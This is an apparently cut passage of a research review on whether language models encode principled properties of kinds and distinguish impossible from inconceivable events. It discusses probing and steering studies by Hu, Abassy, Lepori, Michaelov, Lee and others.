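Prasada and others have argued that people can't learn this distinction by association. "Dogs bark" and "dogs wear collars" have the same grammatical form, so a learner can't tell from the sentences which connection is principled. Both properties are also common, so a learner who records only how strongly each is associated with dogs will find two strong associations and no sign of which is principled. On this view the distinction must come from somewhere else, perhaps from an innate way of thinking about kinds. Haward and colleagues compare it to the grammatical difference between count nouns and mass nouns. A four-year-old could treat barking as principled without knowing anything about how dogs produce the sound.

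The claim about grammatical form is too strong. Haward and colleagues point out that "a dog has four legs" can be a statement about dogs in general, while "a barn is red" sounds like a remark about one particular barn. If writers follow this pattern, their text contains some evidence of the distinction, though not in the plural sentences that the argument considers. People presumably also complain about stopped watches more often than about green barns. Learning such patterns would help a network predict text, and a network can store much more about a pair of words than how strongly they are associated. Whether any network learns the distinction this way is an empirical question.

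### Six small models and two large ones

Hu and colleagues presented their work at a conference in 2024 and posted it online in July 2026, so even their newest model, GPT-4, is now old. They wanted to know whether a model's scores could predict which statements were principled once prevalence was taken out. In outline, their regression was

$$\text{type}_i = a + b \cdot \text{score}_i + c \cdot \text{prevalence}_i + \text{error}_i$$

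where the type of statement *i* is 1 if it is principled and 0 if it is statistical, and the prevalence comes from the human raters. The coefficient b is positive if, among statements of equal prevalence, those with higher scores are more often principled. When Hu and colleagues used people's "because" ratings as the score, adding prevalence to the regression hardly changed b.

The six small models were BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT and GPT-2, which have between 11 million and 125 million weights. For these, the score was the cosine similarity between the model's list of numbers for a word such as "airplanes" and its list for a property such as "have wings":

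$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In all six models, principled properties were on average more similar to their kinds than statistical ones. But most of the difference disappeared once Hu and colleagues controlled for prevalence, and only ALBERT had a coefficient even marginally above zero.

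In *Failures and Successes*, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the "because" sentences directly and asked for a whole-number rating from −3 to 3, fifteen times for each statement. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's ratings barely predicted the type of statement (t = 2.05, p = 0.04), while GPT-4's predicted it well (t = 5.18). Here t is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 is usually considered statistically significant. GPT-3.5's result just meets that standard, though the paper credits only GPT-4 with succeeding.

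The small models were not given the same test as the larger ones, so the results don't establish that bigger models learn the distinction and smaller ones don't. The small models were tested with cosine similarity, which contains nothing that corresponds to "because" and is the same in whichever order the two vectors are compared. At best it measures how closely wings and airplanes are associated, which is nearer to the plain question than to the one about airplanes *as* airplanes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had extra training in answering questions. Hu and colleagues' results don't show how GPT-4 would have done on vector similarity, or how a small model trained to answer questions would have done on the "because" sentences.

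Later results suggest that the method of measurement matters a lot. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured in two ways how acceptable six models with 7 to 9 billion weights found the same generics. One measure was the probability of the property after the kind, for example of "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". The other was the rating a model gave when asked. The probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.39 to 0.46, and the models' ratings did so at 0.51 to 0.84. For Gemma-2, changing only the measure raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.84. In Hu and colleagues' item-by-item comparison of models with people, the correlation rose by about as much, from between 0.21 and 0.28 in the BERT-type models to 0.61 in GPT-4. Probabilities and cosines are different measures, so this doesn't prove that the method explains Hu and colleagues' result,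 but it could explain much of it.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is fairer because both models answered the same questions. But the control for prevalence may still be incomplete, because each statement had only about ten human prevalence ratings and the averages are somewhat noisy. A model with a better estimate of how common wings and passengers are could use that estimate to predict the type of statement, even after the regression controlled for the human ratings.

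Hu and colleagues call the GPT-4 result a proof in principle that a system can learn "sophisticated causal models" of things and their properties from language alone. That claim goes well beyond what the ratings show. A causal model of airplanes would have to predict what happens to a flight if the wings come off, and Hu and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4 about that. The ratings do count against the claim that text can't teach the distinction between principled and merely statistical properties.

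### Why acceptance is a weak test

Abassy and colleagues mostly studied a different judgement, namely whether a model accepts a plain generic such as "ducks lay eggs". People accept this sentence even though male ducks don't lay eggs, but they don't accept "ducks are female", which is true of at least as many ducks. Such examples have persuaded many researchers that generics express something other than frequency.

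Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The Language of Generalization*, offer an explanation that uses only frequency and context. On their account, a generic means that the property's prevalence p is above some threshold θ, but the sentence leaves the threshold vague. A listener therefore starts with beliefs about how common the property is in kinds generally, and shifts them upwards:

$$L(p \mid \text{generic}) \propto P(p) \cdot P(\theta < p)$$

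A speaker endorses the generic if it would bring the listener closer to the truth than saying nothing would. Suppose, to simplify, that no member lays eggs in four-fifths of animal kinds and half the members do in the rest, and that half the members of every kind are female. A listener who hears "robins lay eggs" can rule out zero, so the probability he gives to the true figure of one half rises from 0.2 to 1. "Robins are female" tells him nothing, because he already gave one half a probability of 1. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of endorsing each sentence is

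$$\text{eggs: } \frac{1}{1 + 0.2} \approx 0.83 \qquad\qquad \text{female: } \frac{1}{1 + 1} = 0.5$$

People accept "robins lay eggs" but not "robins are female", even though half of all robins have each property. A model that accepts "ducks lay eggs" and hesitates over "ducks are female" may only have learned how common the two properties are across animals. Sentences that explain a property with "because" are more informative. People accept both "tigers are striped" and "mosquitoes carry malaria", but they agree only for tigers that the property is one aspect of being that kind of thing.

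### Characteristic properties in twelve models

Earlier researchers had found that people trade prevalence off against cue validity when they judge generics that ascribe a property to a kind. Abassy and colleagues started from the formula that fits people's ratings:

$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01\,(P \times C)$$

A is acceptability from −3 to +3, P is prevalence from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity from −3 to +3. The last term makes cue validity matter less for common properties. An extra point of cue validity raises acceptability by 1.06 when 10% of the kind have the property, but by only 0.26 when 90% do. This is roughly how "mosquitoes carry malaria" can be acceptable even though few mosquitoes carry it, since an insect that does is very probably a mosquito.

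The experiment covered twelve models: the six with 7 to 9 billion weights, four larger ones, and two recent reasoning models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models combined prevalence and cue validity roughly as people do, though less clearly. They also rated how characteristic each property was of its kind. According to the prompt, a kind is disposed to have its characteristic properties "whether or not every member does", so these ratings are the closest the experiment comes to measuring a principled connection.

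The 84 main test sentences came from a 2013 study by Prasada and three colleagues, who had sorted them into seven types. All twelve models rated the principled types as more characteristic than the others. This is easy because principled properties are usually also more common. The harder comparison is between principled properties, as in "ducks lay eggs", and statistical ones, as in "cars have radios". People estimate that the principled properties in this comparison are less common, at 69% on average against 74%, so a model that relied on frequency would rank them in the wrong order.

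Seven of the twelve models rated the first type as more characteristic even after Abassy and colleagues controlled for each model's own estimates of prevalence. This is better evidence than GPT-4's t of 5.18, because here frequency would predict the opposite result. Size doesn't explain which models passed. The smallest Qwen model, with about 7 billion weights, passed, but a Llama model with 70 billion rated the radios higher, though not significantly. The two reasoning models had the largest differences, of more than 3 points on a scale from −3 to +3. There are only twelve sentences of each type, so some of the five failures may be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

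Characteristicness also affected which generics the models accepted. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are. But when Abassy and colleagues asked the six smaller models to explain their ratings, the explanations tended to mention whether the sentence was accurate and whether it overgeneralised. They then had all twelve models rate each sentence for factual accuracy, and this rating was the best predictor of acceptance in almost every model. On naturally occurring generics, it often doubled the share of the variation in acceptance that the researchers could explain. The ratings of accuracy and overgeneralisation predicted nearly everything about acceptance that prevalence, cue validity and characteristicness did.

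The models rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they considered accurate, so accuracy alone did not determine their judgements. "Humans are over three years old" is true of most humans but is a poor generic. However, judging whether a sentence is true does not separate a necessary relation from a merely regular one. In the town's records, "bachelors are unmarried" and "bachelors own phones" are equally accurate.

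### Moving hidden states along a direction

These ratings show what goes together in a model's answers but not what the model uses to reach them, so Abassy and colleagues looked inside the six smaller models. They recorded each model's hidden states while it read the questions about each factor, and used regression to find a direction for that factor with the others held constant. They then added the direction to the model's hidden state while it read the question about acceptability, and measured the change in its expected rating.

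Pushing towards "factually accurate" raised the acceptability rating in every model, by between 0.59 and 2.50 points per unit of push. Pushing along a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. Pushing towards characteristicness also raised the rating. Because most of the questions used the same scale, a direction might simply make a model answer with a higher number. Overreach is a good check on this because a high number on that question means the sentence claims too much. Pushing towards overreach lowered the acceptability rating in all six models.

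A push can move a hidden state further than any real sentence would. So they also swapped positions along a direction, giving sentences with low ratings for a factor the position of sentences with high ones, and the reverse. The following table sets both effects for characteristicness beside the comparison of ducks and cars:

| Model | "Ducks lay eggs" type minus "cars have radios" type, prevalence controlled | Effect of a push | Effect of a swap |
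|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.16 | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | 1.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.17 (not significant) | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The results in the different columns don't agree very well. Llama-3.1-8B failed to separate the ducks from the radios, yet pushing along its characteristicness direction had the largest effect of all. Qwen2.5-7B did separate them, but a swap of realistic size along its direction had no effect. The directions clearly encode something that affects the models' judgements. It is less clear whether this is the principled connection or a looser sense that the property suits the kind, and a direction fitted to ratings can always encode more than its label describes. The measured effect was also on acceptability,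 and a more informative experiment would test whether pushing along the direction makes the model more likely to say "because it is a car".

### Sentences the models may have read

All of these test sentences were about familiar things, and psychologists had published many of them years earlier. Articles in this field usually print examples along with the answers. Haward and colleagues, for instance, explain that barking is a principled property of dogs and wearing a collar is not. The 84 sentences that Abassy and colleagues took from the 2013 study were probably available to every model they tested. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. If GPT-4 learned from psychology articles which properties people call principled, it still learned the distinction from language. But it would have learned it from explicit explanations, which the argument about association did not address.

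Memory of the articles can't easily explain the whole pattern. Larger models usually remember more of what they have read, so the Llama model with 70 billion weights should have done better than a Qwen model a tenth of its size. Familiarity with definitions is harder to rule out. A model could rate "because they are airplanes" highly for any property that often occurs in definitions, as wings presumably do more than passengers, just as a probe for necessity might detect only textbook style.

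Testing models on invented kinds would help. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (Haward, 2021) tests whether principled connections structure people's ideas of kinds they have only just learned about. A researcher could tell a model that a trell is a tool for opening oysters, that nine in ten trells open oysters, and that nine in ten are green. The two properties are then equally common by stipulation, and no article about trells exists. A model that distinguishes principled from merely statistical properties should classify a trell that can't open an oyster as needing repair, but not a blue one. This tests whether the model applies what it has learned about tools in general to a new kind.

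### Exceptions

A model that also passed with trells would distinguish what belongs to a kind from what is merely common in it, which is more than tracking frequency. It might still not encode any conceptual necessity, because a principled connection allows exceptions. A dog that loses a leg is still a dog, and an architect who never gets a commission is still an architect.

Prasada and Dillingham distinguished principled connections from logical ones, but the usual tests don't keep them apart. Haward and colleagues count the three sides of a triangle as principled along with the barking of dogs, and "it has three sides because it is a triangle" does sound acceptable. The difference appears only when someone describes an exception:

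| Relation | Does "because it is one" sound right? | What is a supposed exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles have three sides | Yes | Not a triangle |
| Dogs have four legs | Yes | A dog with something wrong with it |
| Dogs wear collars | No | An ordinary dog |

A test for conceptual necessity therefore needs the question in the last column, which the regressions on ratings can't replace. Abassy and colleagues included 20 sentences that place one category inside another, such as "ants are insects", which come closest to definitions. They had to leave these out of their analysis of characteristicness because, with so few sentences, it was too closely related to prevalence and cue validity to separate from them. A relation with no exceptions also has a prevalence of 100%, so there is no variation in prevalence to control for.

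Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, come closer to the missing question. They gave 28 models one-step arguments with generics as premises, in 20 patterns that logicians have studied. In one pattern, the premises are that dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog. It is reasonable to conclude that Fido is hairy, since being an exception in one respect doesn't make him an exception in others. In another, the premises are that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies unless we learn otherwise. Kirkpatrick and Sterken call such conclusions defeasible because, unlike deductive ones, they can be overturned by further information.

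Several of the best models handled most of the defeasible patterns well, although asking them to reason step by step often made them worse. Accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points among models that had scored above 75% without step-by-step reasoning. But most of the 28 models either failed to distinguish defeasible inferences from deductive ones or treated generics as if they began with "all". Newer models may well do better.

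A model that interprets "dogs have four legs" as "all dogs have four legs" should conclude that three-legged Fido isn't a dog, so its correct answer that a four-sided figure isn't a triangle wouldn't show that it treats triangles differently from dogs. A model that treats every generic as allowing exceptions would make the opposite error and accept the four-sided figure as an unusual triangle. To show that it encodes that triangles must have three sides, a model has to accept Fido as a dog and reject the figure as a triangle, preferably when neither the dog nor the triangle appeared in its training data.

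## Experiments on impossible and inconceivable events

A three-legged dog is unusual, but a four-sided triangle is impossible. In general, a relation is necessary exactly when its failure is impossible. In the notation of modal logic, where □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly" and ¬ means "not",

$$\Box(\text{bachelor} \rightarrow \text{unmarried}) \iff \neg\Diamond(\text{bachelor} \wedge \text{married})$$

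A model that encodes being unmarried as a necessary part of being a bachelor should treat a married bachelor differently from a bachelor who is merely rare, such as one who is 110 years old. Some researchers study this with formal problems in modal logic. Others give models ordinary sentences about strange events and check whether the models' probabilities or hidden states distinguish the impossible events from the unlikely ones.

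### Cakes in freezers and cakes in sighs

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, used 70 items and 149 participants to find out whether people distinguish two ways in which an event can be out of the question. In one item, somebody bakes a cake in an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. Each version belongs to a different modal category:

| Modal category | Meaning | Baking a cake in ... | Cooling a drink with ... |
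|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | an oven | ice |
| Improbable | Possible but not commonplace | an airfryer | snow |
| Impossible | Against the laws of nature, though it might happen under other laws | a freezer | fire |
| Inconceivable | Such a basic error of meaning that nobody can assess whether it is possible | a sigh | yesterday |

The labels are less precise than the definitions, and some events labeled "impossible" can happen. A gas-powered caravan fridge cools drinks with a flame, and someone could bake a cake in a walk-in freezer with a camping stove. "Impossible" here means roughly that most people would expect the attempt to fail.

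The participants rated both the impossible and the inconceivable events as having almost no chance of happening, but they still sorted them into different categories. So people know something about these events that a scale of likelihood doesn't capture. For example, someone who tries to bake a cake in a freezer ends up with cold batter, but it is hard to say what trying to bake one in a sigh would involve.

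Language models tend to rank such sentences in the order of the table, giving the probable ones the highest probability and the inconceivable ones the lowest. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) later reused the sentences in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. They report that Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimated that sentences in all four categories appear about equally often in natural text, which makes it less likely that a model sorts them by how often it has read them. They also report that larger models were not substantially better than smaller ones at separating the categories by probability.

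The order is a little suspicious, though, because people gave the freezer event and the sigh event the same near-zero likelihood. A number that separates the two presumably measures something other than likelihood.

### What a sentence's probability measures

Researchers usually score a sentence by adding the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \sum_i \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

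If two sentences differ only in the last word, comparing their probabilities cancels out the words before it. The result then depends on the probabilities the model assigns to each last word and to the full stop after it.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used such probabilities to compare pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models were better at telling possible events from impossible ones than at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But the journal version (Kauf, 2023) reports that the scores also depended on surface features of the sentences. They were consistent between active and passive versions of a sentence, but less so between sentences with the same meaning in different words. A synonym doesn't change which event a sentence describes, so a score that measured only whether the event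 is possible would not have changed either.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, because the possible sentence was usually also the typical one and its words suited the topic. They separated these properties by changing the last word of sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...":

| Last word | Possible | Typical | Related to the topic |
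|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

Medications and stamps aren't alive, so they can't discover anything. Michaelov and colleagues counted a model as correct on a pair if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They tested up to 35 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, on 154 pairs per comparison in English and 57 per comparison in Mandarin. All were base models, which complete text and haven't had the extra training that produces a chatbot.

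The models could generally tell "doctor" from "stamp", but every model scored at chance or below, in both languages, when choosing between "guest" and "medication". To see whether size would help, Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion weights and has saved copies from different stages of training. Accuracy on the other English comparisons generally rose during training, but accuracy on "guest" against "medication" never rose above chance, and the larger models tended to get worse at it.

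Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may be relying on typicality and relatedness "rather than actual world knowledge". The probabilities don't support a conclusion that strong, because networks are trained to predict words, and a writer who has just mentioned a disease and a cure is much more likely to mention medication than a guest. The models also did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common, although a word's frequency has nothing to do with what can happen.

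People also expect words related to the topic. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Metusalem and others, in which people read about a visit to an art museum that ended with waiting in a long "painting" or "toothbrush". They were equally unlikely to suggest either word, but while reading they predicted "painting" more strongly. This does not show that they thought a person could wait in a painting.

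The experiment shows that a sentence's probability should not be read as the model's estimate of whether an event can happen. The probability combines topic, word frequency, typicality and perhaps possibility into one number, and in the difficult pairs the first three outweigh possibility. The network might still separate possible from impossible events in its hidden states.

### Building a direction for impossibility

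Lepori and colleagues looked there, and built what they call modal difference vectors. These are directions in the space of hidden states, one for each pair of modal categories. The procedure for "probable" and "impossible" is as follows:

1. Take two sentences that differ in one respect, such as a drink chilled using ice and a drink chilled using fire.
2. Run each sentence through the model separately, and record the hidden state at the final full stop, by which point the network has processed every word.
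3. Subtract the hidden state of the impossible sentence from that of the probable one.
4. Average the differences over all such pairs.

With *n* pairs, and with r⁺ and r⁻ for the two hidden states in a pair, the vector is

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

The difference for a single pair includes everything that distinguishes ice from fire, such as temperature and danger. Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to one pair and keep what the pairs have in common. If hidden states had only two numbers, and two pairs gave the differences (2, 3) and (2, −3), the average would be (2, 0), which keeps only the part the pairs share.

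To classify a new pair, Lepori and colleagues multiply each hidden state by the vector, number by number, and add the results. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one. In the two-number example, hidden states of (5, 1) and (4, 9) would give totals of 10 and 8, so the first sentence would count as probable.

They built the vectors from Hu, Sosa and Ullman's sentences. To choose a layer, they repeatedly built a vector from four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth. They then rebuilt the vector from all the pairs at the best layer.

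A vector that works on these sentences might have a much narrower meaning than its label implies. The impossible events all break laws of physics, and the inconceivable ones all put something abstract, like a sigh, where the verb needs a physical thing. So Lepori and colleagues tried the same vectors, without any adjustment, on three other collections:

- One collection includes biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings.
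- Another is the English set that Michaelov and colleagues used, which includes research funded by a traveller or by a microscope.
- The last comes from Kauf and colleagues, and includes the teacher and the laptop, where the sentences in a pair contain the same words in a different order.

In models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probabilities for every pair of categories in the new collections. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a press release about the work, reports an accuracy of roughly 85% for even the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible, compared with 50% for guessing. The vectors also worked on the traveller and microscope examples, where the probabilities were systematically wrong.

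This largely settles the disagreement with Michaelov and colleagues. Their finding about probabilities holds, since Lepori and colleagues got the same result on the same kind of sentence. But the hidden states contain information about the categories that is hard to see in the probabilities.

It is less clear what that information is. As a control, Lepori and colleagues took the three directions along which hidden states vary most in ordinary Wikipedia text, and used whichever best sorted the original pairs. These directions did worse overall, but they and the difference vectors were among the best methods on sentences like the one about the microscope. A direction that is prominent in ordinary text therefore seems to be enough to sort those sentences. This is consistent with Kauf's report that plausibility is one of the dimensions that organise a model's hidden states. A difference vector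 may be detecting general oddness in such pairs rather than a modal category.

The classifier's task is also easier than labeling a single sentence. It receives two sentences from two known categories, such as impossible and improbable, and only has to decide which is which. A user who wants to know whether a single event is impossible has no second sentence to compare it with.

### Size, training and the order in which distinctions appear

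The results were mixed for models with fewer than 2 billion weights. The vectors did worse than in larger models, and sentence probabilities were better than the vectors at telling probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues infer that the smaller models have no single direction that covers both a laptop buying a teacher and a cake being inside a sigh.

The 2 billion figure comes from only eleven models, five larger and six smaller. Four of the smaller six are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and was trained on much less text than the others. Size is therefore partly confounded with age and training data, so it would be unwise to treat 2 billion as a threshold. Any model in wide use today is probably far larger.

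Lepori and colleagues also checked when each distinction becomes available. They compared models of different sizes, early and late layers in each of the larger models, and saved copies of one 7-billion-weight model, OLMo-2-7B, from different stages of its training. The order was the same each time:

1. inconceivable against everything else
2. probable against impossible
3. probable against improbable
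4. improbable against impossible

Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones. Hu, Sosa and Ullman had found a similar order in sentence probabilities during training.

Inconceivability appears in the smallest models and the earliest layers, which may disappoint anyone who hoped it would be a difficult, philosophical category for models to learn. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the models may be using patterns in which words go together, and this seems right. A network that has learned only that a place or container usually follows "baked a cake inside a" can assign "sigh" a low probability without knowing anything about cakes. Telling a freezer from an airfryer, however, requires some knowledge of what each one does.

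Another gap affects the comparison closest to conceptual necessity, between impossible and inconceivable events. None of the three new collections contains both kinds of event, so Lepori and colleagues could test the vector that separates them only on the sentences by Hu, Sosa and Ullman. In all of those sentences, the inconceivable version contains something abstract in the wrong place. The claim that models separate impossible from inconceivable events in general therefore has much less support than the other claims.

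### Cleaning a cloud

The expert labels are not the only standard of comparison. Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict how people sort events, including events on which people disagree. They measured each sentence's position along three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a regression that converts the three positions into the share of people who choose each category, and tested it on sentences they had left out of the fitting. These are some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights:

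| Someone is about to ... | People who answered "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Predictions from sentence probability barely change from row to row, while the vectors' predictions follow people's answers fairly closely. The vectors also did better than the alternatives across the full sets of sentences. Sentence probability was at a disadvantage because it supplies one number per sentence and the vectors supply three. However, random directions and the prominent directions from Wikipedia text also supplied three, and they still did worse than the vectors.

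In the row about five days, nearly half the participants called it impossible to stay awake that long, although people have stayed awake for longer. The regression is supposed to predict opinion, so reproducing a common mistake counts as success. That is fine for psychology, but an engineer who used the vectors to find out what can't happen would get something closer to people's opinions.

The same is true of disagreement. Lepori, quoted by Brown University, says that when half the participants called an event impossible and half called it improbable, the predictions were often near 50% as well. One example is cleaning a floor with a hat. Whether a hat can clean a floor doesn't depend on how many people think it can, although the meaning of "clean" perhaps depends on how people use the word.

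Lepori and colleagues then investigated what the vectors correspond to by comparing sentences' positions along them with people's ratings of the same sentences. Positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated with how likely people found the events. Positions along the improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, how easy the sentence is to imagine, whether it makes sense and how grammatical it is, so it is hard to say what this vector represents.

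The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it makes people think of physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues propose that people may use imagination to tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, and they connect this with Hume, who took what we can imagine as a guide to what is possible. The vector could instead represent whether a sentence contains something abstract, which would produce much the same correlations. They built it from sentences in which the inconceivable version contains something like a sigh or a yesterday, which is hard to picture because it is not a physical object.

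### Pushing a model towards the impossible

Lepori and colleagues used steering to test whether the models rely on these directions, and they call the evidence preliminary. They wrote 30 new sentence openings, such as "Someone fixed the car with a", and had two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, complete them. At each generated token, they added a difference vector, multiplied by five, to the model's hidden states at one layer.

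Without steering, Gemma-2-2B's completions about how to fix the car included a hammer and a screwdriver, or a new engine. Steering towards "impossible" produced completions such as another new car and a broken mirror, while steering towards "inconceivable" produced a smile and a great team. Other results are less convincing because the completions would work. Llama-3.2-3B, steered towards "inconceivable", produced a hammer, a bat and a club as things to hit a ball with. Gemma-2-2B, steered towards "impossible", produced a laser as a way to measure furniture.

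Lepori and colleagues measured how surprising the steered completions were to the same model without steering. Surprise generally rose from no steering to "improbable", then "impossible", then "inconceivable". But almost any strong disturbance will make a model's output more surprising. The vectors may also differ in length, in which case multiplying each by five would disturb the model more with some than with others. Their only baseline was no steering. Abassy and colleagues, in their work on generics, also steered along random directions, and the same control would help here. It would help even more to have people sort the completions into the four categories without knowing which vector produced each one.

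### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

None of these sentences is a contradiction. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) used material that comes closer, including a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and an object that is entirely red and not red at the same time. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a chat model with 4 billion weights, very small by current standards.

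Lee started from 17 cases. Each had an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same topic, which makes 85 prompts. The control for the square circle, for example, was a square drawn inside a circle. The model had to give each statement one of four labels:

- "Coherent" is for a consistent situation.
- "Contradiction" is for conditions that can't all hold together.
- "Paradox" is for apparent contradictions that come from self-reference, circularity, infinity or a system of rules, such as "This sentence is false".
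- "Underdetermined" is for open conceptual questions, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every plank.

The model gave the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts (55.3%), while a program that always answered "paradox" would have scored 38%. The model answered "paradox" for 58 prompts, including 31 of the 32 paradoxes, but also half of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. If answers are scored only on whether they separate coherent statements from the rest, the model's accuracy rises to 82.4%, but a program that never answered "coherent" would score 80%. The model labelled only 7 of the 17 coherent statements as coherent.

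Lee then trained a probe at each layer to separate the coherent statements from the rest. All five versions of a case were kept together when the data was split, so no probe was tested on a reworded version of a statement it was trained on. Lee scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on coherent statements and the accuracy on the others. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe reached 0.79, at layer 18 of 34. A classifier that used only the length of the prompt scored 0.54, one that used only its words scored 0.49, and one that used only its strings of letters scored 0.52. After a correction for the number of layers tried, the probability of a score of 0.79 or higher arising by chance was below 2%.

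The hidden states separate the coherent statements from the others better than the model's answers do. This doesn't show that they separate them by coherence, because every coherent statement in the experiment is a control and every other statement is a philosophical puzzle or a rewording of one. A probe that detected whether a statement sounds like a famous puzzle would get the same score as one that detected inconsistency. Lee acknowledges this confound and thinks the poor results of the word-based classifiers reduce it but don't remove it.

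The word-count classifiers may not make it much less likely that the network was responding to the prompts' style. They were trained on only about 70 prompts, whereas the network had already been trained on a great deal of philosophy. It could recognise the style of a puzzle from wording that the classifiers would never learn to use from so few examples. A better set of prompts would include coherent statements in the same style, such as "The object is entirely red and not blue at the same time and in the same respect".

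Lee also trained probes to predict the model's own label instead of the expected one. The best probe reached 0.92, but the model had labeled only 12 statements coherent, so the estimate is unstable. Using a sparse autoencoder, Lee found features that were more active for one label than for the others. One was active on three of the paradoxes (9%) and on nothing else, but with 16,384 features, at least one would probably match three prompts by chance. Lee calls these features candidates and doesn't claim that the experiment found a concept of impossibility.

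The experiment also can't show whether the model distinguishes impossibility from plain falsehood, because it has no separate label for coherent but false statements. For example, "The Moon is smaller than a bicycle" would be labeled coherent. Showing that falsehood and impossibility have different directions would require many false but possible statements, and a check that a direction for falsehood doesn't also pick out impossible statements.

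### Where a married bachelor belongs

In the work by Lepori and colleagues, "impossible" mostly means a breach of physics or biology, and "inconceivable" mostly means a category mistake, which pairs a verb with the wrong sort of thing. A married bachelor fits neither description, because no law of physics prevents a bachelor from being married, and bachelors are the sort of thing that can get married. Inconceivable events may also be hard to picture, but a picture of a married bachelor would look like any other picture of a husband.

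Inconceivable sentences also differ logically from contradictions such as "Some bachelor is married." On the definition that Lepori and colleagues use, nobody can evaluate an inconceivable sentence in any possible world. If so, "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" is neither true nor false, and presumably neither is its denial. "Some bachelor is married" is false in every possible world, so its denial is necessary. Some philosophers would say that category mistakes are false, which would make "Nobody has ever baked a cake inside a sigh" an odd kind of necessary truth. Even on that view, sentences about sighs would be a poor test of a model's grasp of "bachelor."

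It would not be hard to add the missing category. A researcher could finish the sentence "Tom, a bachelor, lives with ..." in five ways, and then replace "bachelor" with "plumber":

| Tom lives with ... | If Tom is a bachelor | If Tom is a plumber |
|---|---|---|
| his brother | Probable | Probable |
| a walrus | Improbable | Improbable |
| a thousand-year-old man | Impossible | Impossible |
| a square root | Inconceivable | Inconceivable |
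| his wife | Contradictory | Probable |

Sentence probabilities would presumably do badly here. "His wife" is a very common phrase and suits the topic of bachelors, so a model might well assign it a higher probability than the walrus, just as the models tested by Michaelov and colleagues assigned the medication a higher probability than the guest. The hidden states are more promising. The two sentences about the wife end in the same words, so those words could not explain a difference between the sentences' positions along the improbable–impossible vector. If the model encodes what "bachelor" excludes, changing Tom's description should move the sentence about his wife a long way along this vector and the other four hardly at all.

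## Relations between concepts in a model's internal vectors

The modal difference vectors in the work by Lepori and colleagues sort whole sentences. A model might also encode a relation between two concepts, such as that every dog is an animal, in the arrangement of their vectors. If the vector for dogs contained the whole vector for animals, a researcher could find the relation by measuring angles between vectors, without prompting the model.

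### Right angles between broad and narrow concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, claim that something like this is true of the last step of a model's computation. At that step, the network has a final hidden state λ(x) for the text so far and a fixed vector γ(y) for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two, number by number, and adds the results to get a score for the token. The token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

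$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

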